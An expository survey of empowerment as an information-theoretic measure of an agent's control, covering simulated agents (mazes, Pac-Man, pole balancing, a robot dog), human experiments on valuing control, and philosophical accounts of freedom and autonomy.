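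In the puzzle with 229 states, three boxes sit in side rooms where a careless push can trap them permanently. The player had no instructions to rescue them. With 14 moves, a five-step forecast and room for four sequences, the player found the best available rescue for the first, second and third boxes in 81%, 43% and 69% of runs, respectively. The second box was too far away to bring all the way out in 14 moves.

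These are good results for a method with no goal, but someone still has to choose n and m, and anything more than n + m steps ahead has no effect on the measure.

### Death as zero

An agent loses all its options when it dies. Klyubin and colleagues suggest adding a predator to the maze and assuming that all of the agent's actions have the same effect once the predator has eaten it, which makes its empowerment zero. Average distance would be a poor guide in such a maze, because a central cell is no advantage if the predator is in it.

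Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to death, and say that maximising empowerment therefore gives an agent a natural aversion to dying. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) makes the weaker claim that entering a state that no action can ever change is sufficient for zero empowerment.

The weaker claim is easier to defend because living agents can also have zero empowerment. A patient under general anaesthetic can't affect anything they will sense in the next ten minutes. With a horizon of a day, the patient's score is positive, but a dead person's score is zero at every horizon. The horizon can also be too long for a mortal agent. If the measure counts only what a person senses 200 years from now, everyone scores zero, free or imprisoned.

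An agent may not avoid death even if death has a value of zero. Plain n-step empowerment counts the states the agent could be in at the end, and being dead in a particular place can count as one of them. Suppose one corridor leads to four safe rooms, and another leads to five rooms, four of which contain a predator. If the agent's sensor would still distinguish the rooms after its death, the second corridor scores higher, at $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits compared with $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits for the first.

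Anthony and colleagues observed this in a simplified version of Pac-Man, a computer game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. A caught player can no longer move but still observes the game. Without a second stage, players with a four-step horizon survived no longer than players with a one-step horizon, because reaching a state in which they were dead or trapped counted as much as reaching any other. Forecasting even one further step improved survival, because a dead player has only one possible future, and longer forecasts improved it more.

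Players with a forecast often kept a ghost directly behind them, which made its movements predictable. This also preserved the option of dying at a time of the player's choosing, as Anthony and colleagues remark, and empowerment counts that option like any other.

### Balancing a pole

Klyubin and colleagues' 2008 experiment shows how a short horizon can produce behaviour that looks planned. A pole is hinged to the top of a wheeled cart, and the agent pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force. Engineers often use this system to test controllers and normally set the goal of keeping the pole upright, but this agent had no such goal.

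The empowerment calculation covered all 1,024 possible sequences of ten pushes. The sensor recorded only the pole's final angle, divided into 101 equal bins, so empowerment could not exceed $\log_2 101$, or 6.66 bits. Because the outcome is sensitive to the starting position, 625 slightly different states represented each starting state.

If the pole starts at rest, empowerment is highest when the pole is upright. Past a critical angle, empowerment drops abruptly to zero because the pole falls whatever the agent does. The agent can still move the cart, but its sensor doesn't record the cart's position.

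A pole that leans to one side while swinging back towards the vertical has up to 0.07 bits more empowerment than one that is upright and at rest, or about 5% more effective options. But the agent cannot reach these states by its own pushes, so somebody would have to place the pole there.

Klyubin and colleagues then had the agent choose each push by comparing the two states it could reach and picking the push that led to higher ten-step empowerment. This greedy rule looks only eleven steps ahead, one for the actual push and ten for the calculation, yet the agent kept the pole balanced. The short horizon is enough because a fall soon removes the agent's control over the angle, so the score drops while a push can still prevent the fall.

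### Deciding in advance or along the way

The ten pushes in the calculation are open-loop, meaning that the whole sequence is chosen in advance, whereas a person balancing a pole watches it and corrects each push. The greedy agent also reconsiders after every push, but the score that guides it is calculated as if it would not.

The difference matters when something random happens along the way. Suppose a station sends one train to the coast and one to the mountains, and assigns the platforms at random just before departure. A traveller who has to choose a platform before leaving home has no control over the destination, so open-loop empowerment is 0 bits. If the traveller can read the departure board before choosing, they can reach either destination and have 1 bit.

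The ordinary formula for mutual information misses this bit. If the traveller wants each destination equally often, knowing the platform without knowing what the board showed says nothing about where the train went. Capdepuy therefore uses *directed information*, a quantity that James Massey introduced in 1990 for channels with feedback. For two actions and a final reading, with a sensor that shows the full state of the world, it is

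$$I(A_1,A_2 \to S_3) = I(A_1;S_3) + I(A_2;S_3\,|\,S_2,A_1).$$

In the example, $A_1$ is walking into the station, $S_2$ is the board, $A_2$ is the choice of platform and $S_3$ is the destination. The first term is zero and the second is 1 bit. In a deterministic world, an agent that knows the starting state gains nothing from feedback, because it can predict what it will sense.

Salge and colleagues expected closed-loop choice to make little difference in most scenarios. In *Variational Intrinsic Control* (2016), Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra showed that the difference can be large when a world is unpredictable. In their simulated "dangerous grid world", agents that used the open-loop value, which assumes actions are fixed in advance, underestimated their empowerment so badly that they sought out states where they had little of it, while agents that used the closed-loop value preferred the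 centre of the grid. Gregor and colleagues compare open-loop choice to crossing a road without looking at the traffic, and conclude that nobody should use it even to measure empowerment.

The closed-loop value is surely the better measure of a person's freedom, since people can nearly always respond to what happens. The open-loop value can still serve as a lower limit. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that the closed-loop value can never be smaller, because an agent that can respond to its readings can also ignore them.

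A receiver who observes the whole trajectory never gets less information than one who observes only its endpoint, since the endpoint is part of the trajectory. The difference can be large. Suppose someone can spend the evening at a concert, in a restaurant or with friends, but will be home in bed by midnight whichever they choose. If the sensor shows only where they are at midnight, their choice of evening adds nothing to their empowerment. If the sensor's earlier readings count too, the choice adds $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits.

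A drawback of counting the trajectory is that it partly measures the variety of the actions themselves, as the count of paths on the open grid did. Salge and colleagues think the meaning of such versions still needs study.

Researchers use different forms of the measure. Abel and colleagues follow Capdepuy, and *A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value* (2017) derives a way to calculate directed information one step at a time. But Shah and colleagues still define empowerment for a single agent by open-loop actions and a final state, as does *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control*. "Ten-step empowerment" may therefore refer to different quantities in different papers.

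### Empowerment and sensitivity

The upright pole has high empowerment because a small push there has a large effect. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* makes this connection exact for agents whose actions are weak and whose world contains only a little noise. It starts with the path the system would follow if the agent did nothing, then calculates how far a small action $a_r$ at step r would shift the state $x_s$ at a later step s:

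$$\frac{\partial x_s}{\partial a_r} = J_{s-1}\cdots J_{r+1}\,g_r.$$

The matrix $g_r$ gives the action's immediate effect, and each J shows how one time step stretches or shrinks a small difference. Together these derivatives form a sensitivity matrix F. Empowerment, in nats, is then

$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{\sigma_i \ge 0,\;\sum_i \sigma_i = P}\;\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \ln(1 + \rho_i\sigma_i),$$

where P is the total power of the actions and $\sigma_i$ is the part that goes into direction i. The value of $\rho_i$ comes from the matrix F and shows how strongly the system responds in that direction. With the noise and the available power held fixed, empowerment therefore depends only on how sensitive the future is to the agent's actions.

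The paper's first test case is a pendulum one metre long. If it is standing upright and someone gives it a kick of 0.1 radians per second, gravity amplifies the movement, and half a second later it is about 0.073 radians from upright. The same kick moves a hanging pendulum only about 0.032 radians in that time, because gravity pulls it back. After a full second, the upright pendulum has moved 0.37 radians, while the hanging one is almost back at its lowest point.

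In the simulation, the agent could not lift the pendulum directly, because its greatest torque was about a tenth of the torque gravity exerts on a horizontal pendulum. The agent calculated empowerment over half a second and always chose the action that increased it most. It swung the pendulum back and forth for about 13 seconds, got it upright and kept it there. Looking half a second ahead was enough because empowerment kept rising along the way from the bottom to the top. The agent also balanced a double pendulum that it could turn only at the joint between the two links.

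The same formula connects empowerment to *Lyapunov exponents*, which physicists use in chaos theory to measure how quickly tiny differences between two starting states grow. If only a single early action counts and the horizon becomes very long, the sensitivity matrix gives these exponents for the directions in which the agent can push.

The derivation does not apply to agents strong enough to force the outcome they want, and the paper that presents it expresses doubt that the greedy rule could control anything as complex as a humanoid robot.

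A system can be sensitive to an agent's actions without the agent controlling it, because noise passes through the same dynamics as the actions. Opening a window today might change where it rains next month, but so might countless other small disturbances, so nobody could tell from the rain whether the window had been opened. Opening the window has a smaller effect on the air over the next few minutes, but the person who opened it can feel the draught.

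## What the agent knows and feels about its control

Most of the calculations so far measure what an agent's actions could do from a particular state of the world, such as one cell of a maze. The result is the same whether or not the agent knows which state it is in. A visitor who doesn't know which switch works the hall light therefore scores as high as the owner of the house.

Ignorance matters for autonomy because people can use their control only if they know something about what their actions will do. An agent's actual control can exceed the control it knows how to use, and the control it believes it has can differ from both. For example, a pedestrian who presses a disconnected button at a crossing may wrongly believe they can change the signal, while someone who stays in an unlocked room because the door looks locked doesn't realize they could leave.

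### Two rooms with reversed buttons

Suppose an agent is in one of two equally likely rooms, each with a left and a right button. In one room, the left button turns the light on and the right button turns it off. In the other, the buttons do the opposite. The agent can sense only whether the light is on.

If the agent can't tell the rooms apart, either button leaves the light on half the time. H(S) and H(S|A) are both 1 bit, so empowerment is 0 bits. If the agent can tell the rooms apart, it can choose between light and darkness in either, and its empowerment is 1 bit. The buttons work the same way in both cases, so the difference comes from the agent's knowledge.

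Partial knowledge gives a value in between. Suppose a sign on the wall names the room but is wrong one time in ten. An agent that follows the sign gets the light it wants nine times in ten, as with the unreliable switch, so it has 0.53 bits.

Klyubin and colleagues call this *contextual empowerment*. The context K is whatever the agent takes into account before it acts, and it can include anything that the actions themselves don't affect. For each value k of the context, the calculation averages over the states r that the world might be in, finds the capacity of the resulting channel, and then averages these capacities:

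$$p(s|a,k) = \sum_r p(r|k)\,p(s|a,r), \qquad \mathfrak{E}(K) = \sum_k p(k)\,\max_{p(a)} I(A;S\,|\,k).$$

With no context at all, the result is *context-free* empowerment, $\mathfrak{E}_{\text{free}}$, the value for an agent that knows only how likely each state is. If the context is the full state R, the result is the average of the state-dependent values $\mathfrak{E}(r)$. Salge and colleagues give the order of the three:

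$$\mathfrak{E}_{\text{free}} \le \mathfrak{E}(K) \le \mathfrak{E}(R).$$

Klyubin and colleagues explain the first inequality informally by saying that an agent can always ignore the context it knows. The proof, which Salge and colleagues credit to Capdepuy, uses Jensen's inequality, a general rule about averages. It applies because, for fixed action probabilities, the mutual information of a blend of channels is at most the average mutual information of the channels blended.

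So if an agent uses the same action probabilities in every context, namely those that are best without context, the average information is at least $\mathfrak{E}_{\text{free}}$. Choosing the best probabilities separately for each context gives $\mathfrak{E}(K)$, which is at least as large as that average. The same argument gives the other inequality, because the channel for each context is a blend of the channels for individual states. The two rooms are an extreme case because their two perfect channels blend into a useless one.

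The inequality holds on average, so a particular discovery can still lower an agent's empowerment. Suppose the light works normally in one room, but the bulb in the other has burnt out. For an agent that doesn't know which room it is in, "on" works half the time, as with the loose contact, so its empowerment is 0.322 bits. Learning that the bulb works raises this to 1 bit. Learning that the bulb is dead lowers it to 0, though the agent has only discovered that it never had any control in that room. The average of the two values is 0.5 bits, which is higher than 0.322.

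An agent doesn't need to know everything about its situation to have the full value. Suppose a hotel has 100 rooms, and the buttons work one way in half of them and the other way in the rest. Knowing the room number takes 6.64 bits of information, but knowing which way the buttons work takes only 1 bit and is just as useful. Salge and colleagues define the best context as the one with the lowest entropy among those that give the full value:

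$$K_{\text{opt}} = \underset{\mathfrak{E}(K)=\mathfrak{E}(R)}{\arg\min}\; H(K).$$

Such a context groups situations by what the agent can do in them. Klyubin and colleagues suggest that an agent could use this grouping to develop its own concepts of the world, and they tried the idea on a robot.

### A robot and a book

An agent can rarely observe the full state of the world. It can know at most its history of actions and sensor readings, which soon becomes too long to use. Klyubin and colleagues therefore looked for a *context automaton*, a small memory that updates its state with each new action and reading. The best automaton raises contextual empowerment furthest above the context-free value. The agent can estimate both values from its own data.

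The experiment used a Sony AIBO, a robot dog, lying on a desk. Its only action was to tilt its head, and its only sensor was an infrared distance meter in the head, with a range of less than a metre. Every two seconds the robot moved its head to a random angle, and it recorded the distance just before the next movement. Every 200 movements, the researchers put a book in front of the robot for 100 movements. The run lasted 1,000 movements, or a little over half an hour.

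The book changed how tilting the head affected the reading, much as switching rooms changed what the buttons did. Klyubin and colleagues then ran a computer search, using only the robot's own movements and readings, to look for the automaton with two memory states that gave the highest contextual empowerment. They repeated the search for different ways of dividing the angles and distances into bins, so each value below is a range.

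| Context in the calculation | Empowerment |
|---|---|
| None | 0.52 to 2.03 bits |
| Whether the book is there | 0.61 to 2.15 bits |
| State of the best automaton | 0.56 to 2.15 bits |

Where knowing whether the book was present brought a significant gain, the best automata generally came close to matching it. Klyubin and colleagues report that the learned context corresponded well to whether the book was there. The robot's memory thus came to indicate something in the outside world, although nobody had labelled the data with the book's presence.

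The researchers had made this easy. The book was the only outside factor they expected to matter, the automaton had exactly as many states as the book, and the two-second wait kept each movement's effect separate from the previous one's. The gain was also small, at about a tenth of a bit at either end of the range. Still, the experiment illustrates which facts are relevant to an agent's control. Knowing about the book helped only because the book changed how the robot's movements affected its readings.

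### Control that the agent believes it has

A context, as defined here, may be incomplete but contains nothing false. For example, an agent that sees the unreliable sign knows exactly how unreliable the sign is. Real agents can be wrong about how the world works, and Salge and colleagues note that an agent calculating its own empowerment gets only an approximation, which depends on how good its model of the world is.

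Papers define "objective" and "subjective" empowerment differently. Klyubin and colleagues call empowerment objective if the context is the full state of the world, and subjective if the context includes only what the agent has sensed. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, call it objective if it uses the true probabilities that link actions to observations, and subjective if it uses the probabilities that the agent believes. In this second sense, the pedestrian at the disconnected button has 1 bit of subjective empowerment and 0 bits of objective empowerment.

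An agent's objective and subjective empowerment can be equal even if its belief is wrong. Suppose an agent is certain that it is in the room where the left button turns on the light, but it is really in the room where the right button does. Both values are 1 bit, yet the agent presses the wrong button every time. Empowerment depends on how well the buttons' effects can be told apart, and the mistaken belief only swaps those effects.

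Wilson and colleagues also separate potential empowerment, which assumes that the agent could choose any action, from actual empowerment, which takes its goals into account. In a football example they borrow from Polani, a player with the ball can send it in many directions, but in front of an open goal, a player who wants to score has only one. They would most like to measure "true empowerment", what an agent can really do given both its errors and its goals, but they have no working definition of it, so they use subjective potential empowerment instead.

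Wilson and colleagues use a T-shaped maze as their example. One arm contains cheese and the other an electric shock, and the two arrangements are equally likely. The agent can go left, go right, or go down to a cue, an arrow that points to the cheese. An agent that enters an arm cannot leave, so it observes the same cheese or the same shock from then on. The agent can sense only cheese, shock, a left arrow or a right arrow. Wilson and colleagues gave it correct beliefs about how the maze works, so its subjective and objective empowerment are equal.

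| Situation | Empowerment | Effective number of options |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 bit | 2 |
| After entering either arm | 0 bits | 1 |
| After seeing the cue | 1.585 bits | 3 |

At the start, the agent can go left, go right or go to the cue. Going left and going right count as one option because each leads to cheese half the time and to a shock half the time, so the agent has two options. Once it has seen the arrow, it knows which arm holds the cheese, so all three actions lead to different observations. In an arm, every action leads to the same observation.

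The agent in this example follows *active inference*, a theory from neurobiology in which an agent chooses actions it expects to bring preferred observations and reduce its uncertainty. It plans only one step ahead, so it cannot foresee that the cue will help it reach the cheese. It goes to the cue anyway because the arrow gives it one bit of information. This raises its empowerment, although it isn't trying to do so. Wilson and colleagues propose that exploration generally increases empowerment. They add that an agent needs some empowerment to explore at all, since a trapped agent can learn nothing from its actions.

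The maze supports this only in a case where the one thing left to learn is helpful. With the burnt-out bulb, learning lowers the score. The result also depends on what the agent senses. Wilson and colleagues built a minimal maze because in a standard software version the agent also observes its own position. Going left and going right then give different observations from the start, so empowerment is already at its maximum before the agent has seen the cue, even though it knows no more about where the cheese is than the agent in the minimal maze does.

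The two rooms have the same problem. Suppose the room number lights up only after the agent presses a button. The number and the light together identify the button it pressed, so the formula gives 1 bit, although the agent could not turn the light on deliberately. Empowerment measures how well the outcome identifies the action. Unless the agent knows beforehand which action leads to which outcome, this is not the same as being able to choose the outcome.

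Wilson and colleagues suggest counting only the observations that the agent has preferences about, here cheese and shock. This would solve the problem in the maze, but the result would then depend on the agent's goals. They also describe the three scores as low, intermediate and high agency, and propose using such scores to classify AI systems.

### Helplessness, frustration and flow

Psychologists studied related ideas before empowerment was introduced. Salge and colleagues mention Oesterreich, who argued that people should act so that different actions lead to perceivably different outcomes, a property Oesterreich called *efficiency divergence*. They also mention Martin Seligman's *learned helplessness*. In Seligman's view, people learn to avoid situations where their actions seem to have random effects or none, and being unable to avoid these situations can harm their mental health.

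In *Instrumental Divergence and the Value of Control*, Mistry and Liljeholm (2016) describe the classic experiment in which Seligman and Maier gave dogs electric shocks that they could not escape. Later, the dogs failed to escape shocks they could have avoided. In a similar experiment, people who had faced unsolvable problems were less likely to solve anagrams afterwards.

The state-dependent formula does not measure this kind of helplessness. A dog that could jump to safety can reach more than one distinguishable outcome, whether or not it tries. If the dog has learned that nothing it does matters, its subjective empowerment is close to zero, and because it no longer tries, it is unlikely to find out that the situation has changed.

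Some research links empowerment to feelings. Salge and colleagues cite a study in which people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when their empowerment was high. *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Melnikoff and colleagues that connects empowerment with "flow", a feeling of effortless mastery.

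### Choosing rooms where choices matter

Mistry and Liljeholm tested whether people prefer situations in which their choices make a difference. Their measure, *instrumental divergence*, is how much the outcome probabilities differ between two actions. They calculate it as the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which equals the mutual information between action and outcome when the agent picks both actions equally often. Empowerment is the maximum of this mutual information over all possible action probabilities. The two measures have the same value in these experiments because equal probabilities give the maximum.

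Twenty-four students played imaginary slot machines that gave coloured tokens. Two of the four machines gave a green token 70% of the time and a red one 30% of the time. The other two gave blue instead of green, with the same odds. In each of 36 rounds, a student chose one of two rooms, each with two machines, and then played six times in that room. The divergence is 0 bits in a room with two machines of the same kind and 0.7 bits in a room with one of each, where any token except a red one shows which machine the student played.

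When both rooms paid the same on average, the students chose the mixed room significantly more often than chance. Mistry and Liljeholm interpret this as a sign that people may value control for its own sake.

A wish to earn more could also explain this preference. The token values changed every few rounds, always after the students had committed to a room, and only a mixed room let them switch to whichever machine had become better. Mistry and Liljeholm acknowledge that the preference might have been weaker or absent if the values had stayed fixed.

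In some rounds the rooms paid different amounts of imaginary money. When the room with identical machines paid $2.30 per play and the mixed room $1.95, the students' choices did not differ significantly from chance. When the room with identical machines paid only $1.60, the students clearly preferred the mixed room. Mistry and Liljeholm take this asymmetry to suggest that the students gave up money for control. But the $1.95 is the average of one machine that paid $2.30 and another that paid $1.60, so students could have chosen the mixed room without giving up any money, by always playing the better machine.

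A second experiment, also with 24 students, separated control from variety. In every round, one of the two rooms was on "auto-play", with a computer alternating between the machines while the student watched. A mixed room on auto-play still produced all three colours, but the student had no influence over them. The students preferred the mixed room when they could play it themselves, but not when it was on auto-play. They also favoured playing for themselves more strongly when both rooms were mixed than when neither was. These results match the formula for empowerment, which subtracts any variety that the agent does not control.

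### Rival notions of being in control

Someone can feel in control because they can do many things, because they can count on certain results, or because a great deal is possible. In *Testing an Integrative Framework for the Sense of Control*, Modirshanechi, Dayan and Schulz (2025) derive all three notions by defining the sense of control as how ready a person is to collect rewards that nobody has announced yet.

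In their model, someone waits in a state s until a randomly chosen goal appears, and then has one action to reach it. The best state to wait in depends on what the person wants to maximise:

- For the highest average reward, what matters is the number of distinct actions.
- For the best chance of a guaranteed reward, it is the number of outcomes that the person can reach with certainty.
- For the best chance that a reward is at least possible, it is the number of outcomes that the person might reach.

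According to Modirshanechi and colleagues, each earlier measure of control captures only one of these notions, and different measures capture different ones. Their own measure, *degree-ℓ empowerment*, covers all three. It starts with how reliably the person can reach each next state s′ by choosing the best action for it:

$$p_{\max}(s'|s) = \max_a p(s'|s,a).$$

It then adjusts these values to favour either certainty or possibility, depending on the degree ℓ, and combines them over all next states. A simple formula with these properties is the sum of $p_{\max}(s'|s)^{\ell}$ over all s′. Unlikely outcomes count for less when ℓ is above 1 and for more when it is below 1.

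For example, suppose an agent has two actions in each of two rooms. In the first room, each action always leads to its own place. In the second, each action leads to one of two places with equal probability, and the actions have no places in common, so there are four possible places in all.

| Degree ℓ | Room with two certain outcomes | Room with four possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.83 |
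| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |

Channel capacity is 1 bit in both rooms because the place always reveals which action the person took. The original form of empowerment therefore agrees with degree 1 in this example, and neither room is better than the other.

Modirshanechi and colleagues tested the measure on 71 people. On each of 132 trials, a participant saw two small virtual rooms and chose the better one for collecting a gold coin, which would appear at a random place along the edge. The rooms differed in how many actions they offered and how unpredictable the results of those actions were. Participants knew that the experimenter would then choose the best action for them.

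Degree-ℓ empowerment best explained the choices of 50 people, predicting more than 80% of those choices. Of these 50 people, 32 favoured rooms where more outcomes were possible, and 18 favoured rooms where outcomes were certain. None had a degree of exactly 1. Another 17 people seemed simply to count the actions, and the remaining four fitted neither description.

These results are evidence against channel capacity as a model of how people judge such rooms. When no two actions can lead to the same outcome, channel capacity depends only on the number of actions, but most participants also cared about how many outcomes each action might have. Two people could reasonably disagree about how much control the same room offers.

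The experiment measured which rooms people thought best for collecting gold, and did not ask them during the game how much in control they felt. A questionnaire at the end provides a weak link to feelings. People who said that their lives depended mainly on their own actions tended to have a lower degree, meaning they put more weight on possibility. Modirshanechi and colleagues say that examining this relationship properly will take more data. *An integrative framework for the human sense of control* similarly proposes that people feel in control when they are ready for tasks that may arise in future.

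### Guessing what will open up options

In the room experiments, people learned beforehand what each action could do, but players of the online game *Little Alchemy 2* have to guess. They start with water, fire, earth and air, and combine two elements at a time to make new ones, such as lava from fire and earth. The game has 720 elements, but only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations produce anything. The game offers no outside reward.

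*Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023) analyses about 4.7 million combinations that 29,493 players tried over three weeks. It defines an element's empowerment as the number of different elements it can produce when combined with others. For example, "human" can produce 83 elements, while "alien" can produce only one, a UFO.

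This measure is related to empowerment, since both count options in a deterministic game. But Brändle and colleagues count what an element could produce with every other element in the game, including those the player doesn't have yet. One-step empowerment would count only the results of combinations the player could make now.

Players can't see these numbers, so Brändle and colleagues had to estimate what a person might expect. They trained neural networks on parts of the game, using data about word meanings, to predict which combinations would work and what they would produce. They then compared each combination a player chose with a random one the player could have tried instead. In the statistical model, expected empowerment influenced choices more (coefficient 0.38) than a preference for elements the player had used less often (0.22). Players were also more likely to keep playing after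 making elements with many uses.

A wish for options is hard to separate from a wish for success, because a combination that fails produces no options either. In one check, Brändle and colleagues compared successful choices only with successful alternatives, and failures only with failures. Using the game's true values, the coefficient for empowerment was 0.08. With so many players, this was still clearly above zero, but it suggests that empowerment has only a modest effect beyond that of success.

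Two smaller versions of the game tested how much the players relied on what they knew about the world. Both had the same 345 discoverable elements and the same successful combinations, and paid 10 cents for each new element. *Tiny Alchemy* (97 players) used ordinary names and pictures, while *Tiny Pixels* (98 players) used meaningless names and scrambled pictures. The coefficient for empowerment was 0.30 in *Tiny Alchemy* and −0.05 in *Tiny Pixels*. Only the players who recognised the elements could guess which ones would lead to more.

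According to *Uncertainty-driven little alchemists*, children seem to pursue empowerment less than adults when they play and rely more on their uncertainty, though the difference shrinks as they get older. Based on a follow-up experiment, the paper attributes this difference to strategy, not to different ideas about what the elements could do.

Lidayan and colleagues calculated channel capacity itself. They had 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 play *Crafter* for up to 20 minutes without a goal or score. In this game, players gather materials, make tools and fight monsters. For each situation, the researchers applied the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to the results the player had seen so far, and treated the results of untried actions as completely unpredictable. The calculated capacity therefore reflects the control the player has discovered, which may be much less than the game allows.

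Adults and children with higher total empowerment also had more achievements, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe, but this does not show that they were seeking empowerment. The total is a sum over all situations, so it tends to grow whenever a player learns to do something in a new situation. A player who made a pickaxe purely out of curiosity would score as high as one who made it to have more options.

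## Free choice as an assumption, and the kind of autonomy measured

The *Crafter* calculation used what each player had discovered about the game, but not how the player decided what to do. It replaced the player's habits with whichever action probabilities gave the highest mutual information. Every empowerment calculation does this, which limits the kind of autonomy it can measure.

Klyubin and colleagues introduced the assumption of free choice in 2005 by asking readers to imagine an agent with "free will", which can perform any sequence of n actions at a given moment. In their 2008 version, the actions of the "empty shell" come from a random source that is independent of everything else in the system. Because of this independence, if a later sensor reading correlates with the source, the agent's actions must have carried the information there.

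### Watching and intervening

Setting actions this way is an intervention in the sense of Judea Pearl, whose theory of causation distinguishes seeing an action from making it happen. If r is the state of the world, the two cases give different probabilities for a reading s:

$$p(s\,|\,a) = \sum_r p(r\,|\,a)\,p(s\,|\,a,r), \qquad p(s\,|\,\text{do}(a)) = \sum_r p(r)\,p(s\,|\,a,r).$$

The left-hand formula contains $p(r|a)$ because an agent may tend to take an action only in certain circumstances. An intervention breaks that link.

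Suppose a thermostat turns the heating on when the day is cold and leaves it off when the day is mild, and both kinds of day are equally common. The room is always at 20 degrees, so someone who only watches will find no mutual information between the heating and the temperature. Now suppose a coin toss controls the heating instead. Heating on a mild day brings the room to 30 degrees, and no heating on a cold day leaves it at 10. An observer can infer the result of the toss from a reading of 10 or 30, but not from a reading of 20, which occurs half the time. The capacity is 0.5 bits, or 1 bit if the thermostat can sense the weather. Observation alone can therefore hide real influence, and it can also suggest influence that doesn't exist, as with the umbrella and the rain.

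Researchers can measure the effects by trying random actions or by working from a full model of the system. Klyubin and colleagues add that, under certain conditions, Pearl's rules make observations sufficient, for example when a simulation shows the whole state at successive steps. The thermostat's records would not be enough because they include no mild day with the heating on.

*Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* points out that an ideal intervention comes from outside the system, whereas a person's beliefs about how the system works usually determine which experiment they try. Intentional actions are often close enough to the ideal to justify causal conclusions, but treating them as independent of the system is still an idealisation, because real choices have causes.

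### Why determinism makes no difference

A chess program may be completely deterministic and open every game with the same move, but it still has 20 legal first moves, and anyone can work out what follows from each. Empowerment similarly depends only on what each action would lead to. Even the random source can be a deterministic program that generates random-looking numbers.

A determinist and a believer in free will can therefore agree on every empowerment value and still disagree about whether the agent could really have acted otherwise. A high value is not evidence for either side.

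The calculation assumes that an action can change while everything else stays as it was. This is harmless if whatever produced the action affects the sensor reading only through the action. A poker player whose hands shake before every bluff is an exception, because the decision to bluff affects the other players through both the bet and the shaking. A researcher who sets only the bet will miss the effect of the shaking.

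### What an agent could do and what it does

Capdepuy calls empowerment a "potential quantity" because it does not depend on the agent's actual controller. The agent also does not have to choose its actions with the probabilities that achieve the maximum. Someone with a reading lamp who did so would switch the light on or off at random every few seconds, with equal probability.

To measure actual influence, Abel and colleagues allow the maximisation to cover a limited set of agents, or even just one. Someone who always leaves the lamp on then has 0 bits of actual empowerment but 1 bit of potential empowerment.

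By this measure, every deterministic agent has zero actual empowerment in every world. An observer who knows the readings so far can predict the agent's next action with certainty, so the action adds no information about what comes next. A deterministic agent can have nonzero empowerment only under the free-choice assumption.

Actual empowerment is a poor measure of autonomy because it increases as an agent's actions become less predictable. A person who tosses a coin to decide whether to keep a promise therefore scores higher than one who always keeps it.

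### Two tenants who stay at home

Suppose two tenants in identical flats both stay in all evening. One considers going to a party but decides to read instead. The other wants to go but can't stop checking the stove. Their empowerment is the same if their bodies and surroundings are the same.

Empowerment does not depend on what the agent usually does, which is right for some purposes. An inspector checking whether a care home locks its residents in needs the same answer whether the residents are restless or placid. If the score depended on their habits, the home could defend a locked door by showing that nobody had ever tried to open it.

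This is a defect if the score is meant to measure how far a person is in charge of their life, because the tenant at the stove has a serious problem that doesn't affect the score. The division between body and controller also looks arbitrary in such cases. A paralysed leg lowers empowerment because it changes what happens when the agent tries to walk, but a fear that keeps someone indoors doesn't, because it affects only which action the agent chooses. With a tic or a seizure, it isn't obvious whether the cause belongs to the body or the controller.

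The framework of Abel and colleagues offers a partial remedy. They note that restricting the set of possible agents, for example by limiting memory or computing power, lowers empowerment. A researcher could likewise exclude any behaviour that the compulsive tenant is incapable of. But the researcher would first have to judge which behaviours are impossible for the tenant rather than merely unlikely, and that cannot be calculated. If the researcher excludes everything the tenant will not in fact do, only the actual behaviour remains, and a fully predictable person would count as having no options.

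### Autonomy as self-government

"Autonomy" has many other meanings. Boden (2008) warned in *Autonomy*, the introduction to a journal issue on the subject, that attempts to clarify the term may not be equivalent or even consistent with each other.

In moral and political philosophy, autonomy usually means self-government. In *Autonomy, Evidence-Responsiveness, and the Ethics of Influence*, Niker, Felsen and colleagues follow the philosopher John Christman in distinguishing it from freedom. Freedom concerns the ability to act, while autonomy concerns whether the desires that move a person to act are independent and authentic. By this distinction, empowerment measures a kind of freedom.

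Philosophers disagree about what makes a desire authentic. In Harry Frankfurt's account, a decision is autonomous if the person wants to have the desire behind it. A smoker who lights a cigarette while wishing to be rid of the craving fails this test. Other philosophers object that indoctrination can shape these higher-order attitudes too, so they also require that a person's values could survive the right kind of critical reflection.

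Niker and colleagues add that a self-governing person must be able to respond to evidence. They use Blöser and colleagues' example of Pat, a 70-year-old who believes that children can flourish only if their parents are married. Pat's son is unmarried, yet Pat's grandchildren are flourishing. The belief fits Pat's other values, and nobody forced it on him, but Niker and colleagues still see a loss of autonomy because he can't revise it in the light of experience.

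None of these conditions affects empowerment, because all of them concern the controller. Pat's score would be the same if he changed his mind or if an advertiser implanted a new desire in him, as long as his surroundings and abilities stayed the same.

### Autonomy as self-determination

Nils Bertschinger and colleagues proposed a measure that keeps the controller in *Autonomy* (2008). They wanted to know how far a system determines its own next state, as opposed to having the environment determine it. If X is the internal state of the system and R is the environment, the simplest version is

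$$A_0 = I(X_{t+1};X_t\,|\,R_t) = H(X_{t+1}\,|\,R_t) - H(X_{t+1}\,|\,X_t,R_t).$$

*Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) names the two components. *Non-heteronomy* means that the environment's history does not determine the agent, and *self-determination* means that the agent's present state determines its next one. In the formula, the first entropy measures non-heteronomy, and subtracting the second removes any variation that the system's own state doesn't explain. Empowerment has the same form, with a sensor reading in place of the next state and a freely chosen action in place of the present state.

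For example, suppose someone either goes out or stays in each day, and the weather is good or bad at random.

| How the person decides | $H(X_{t+1}\mid R_t)$ | $H(X_{t+1}\mid X_t,R_t)$ | $A_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes out when the weather is good | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Tosses a coin | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Strictly alternates | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

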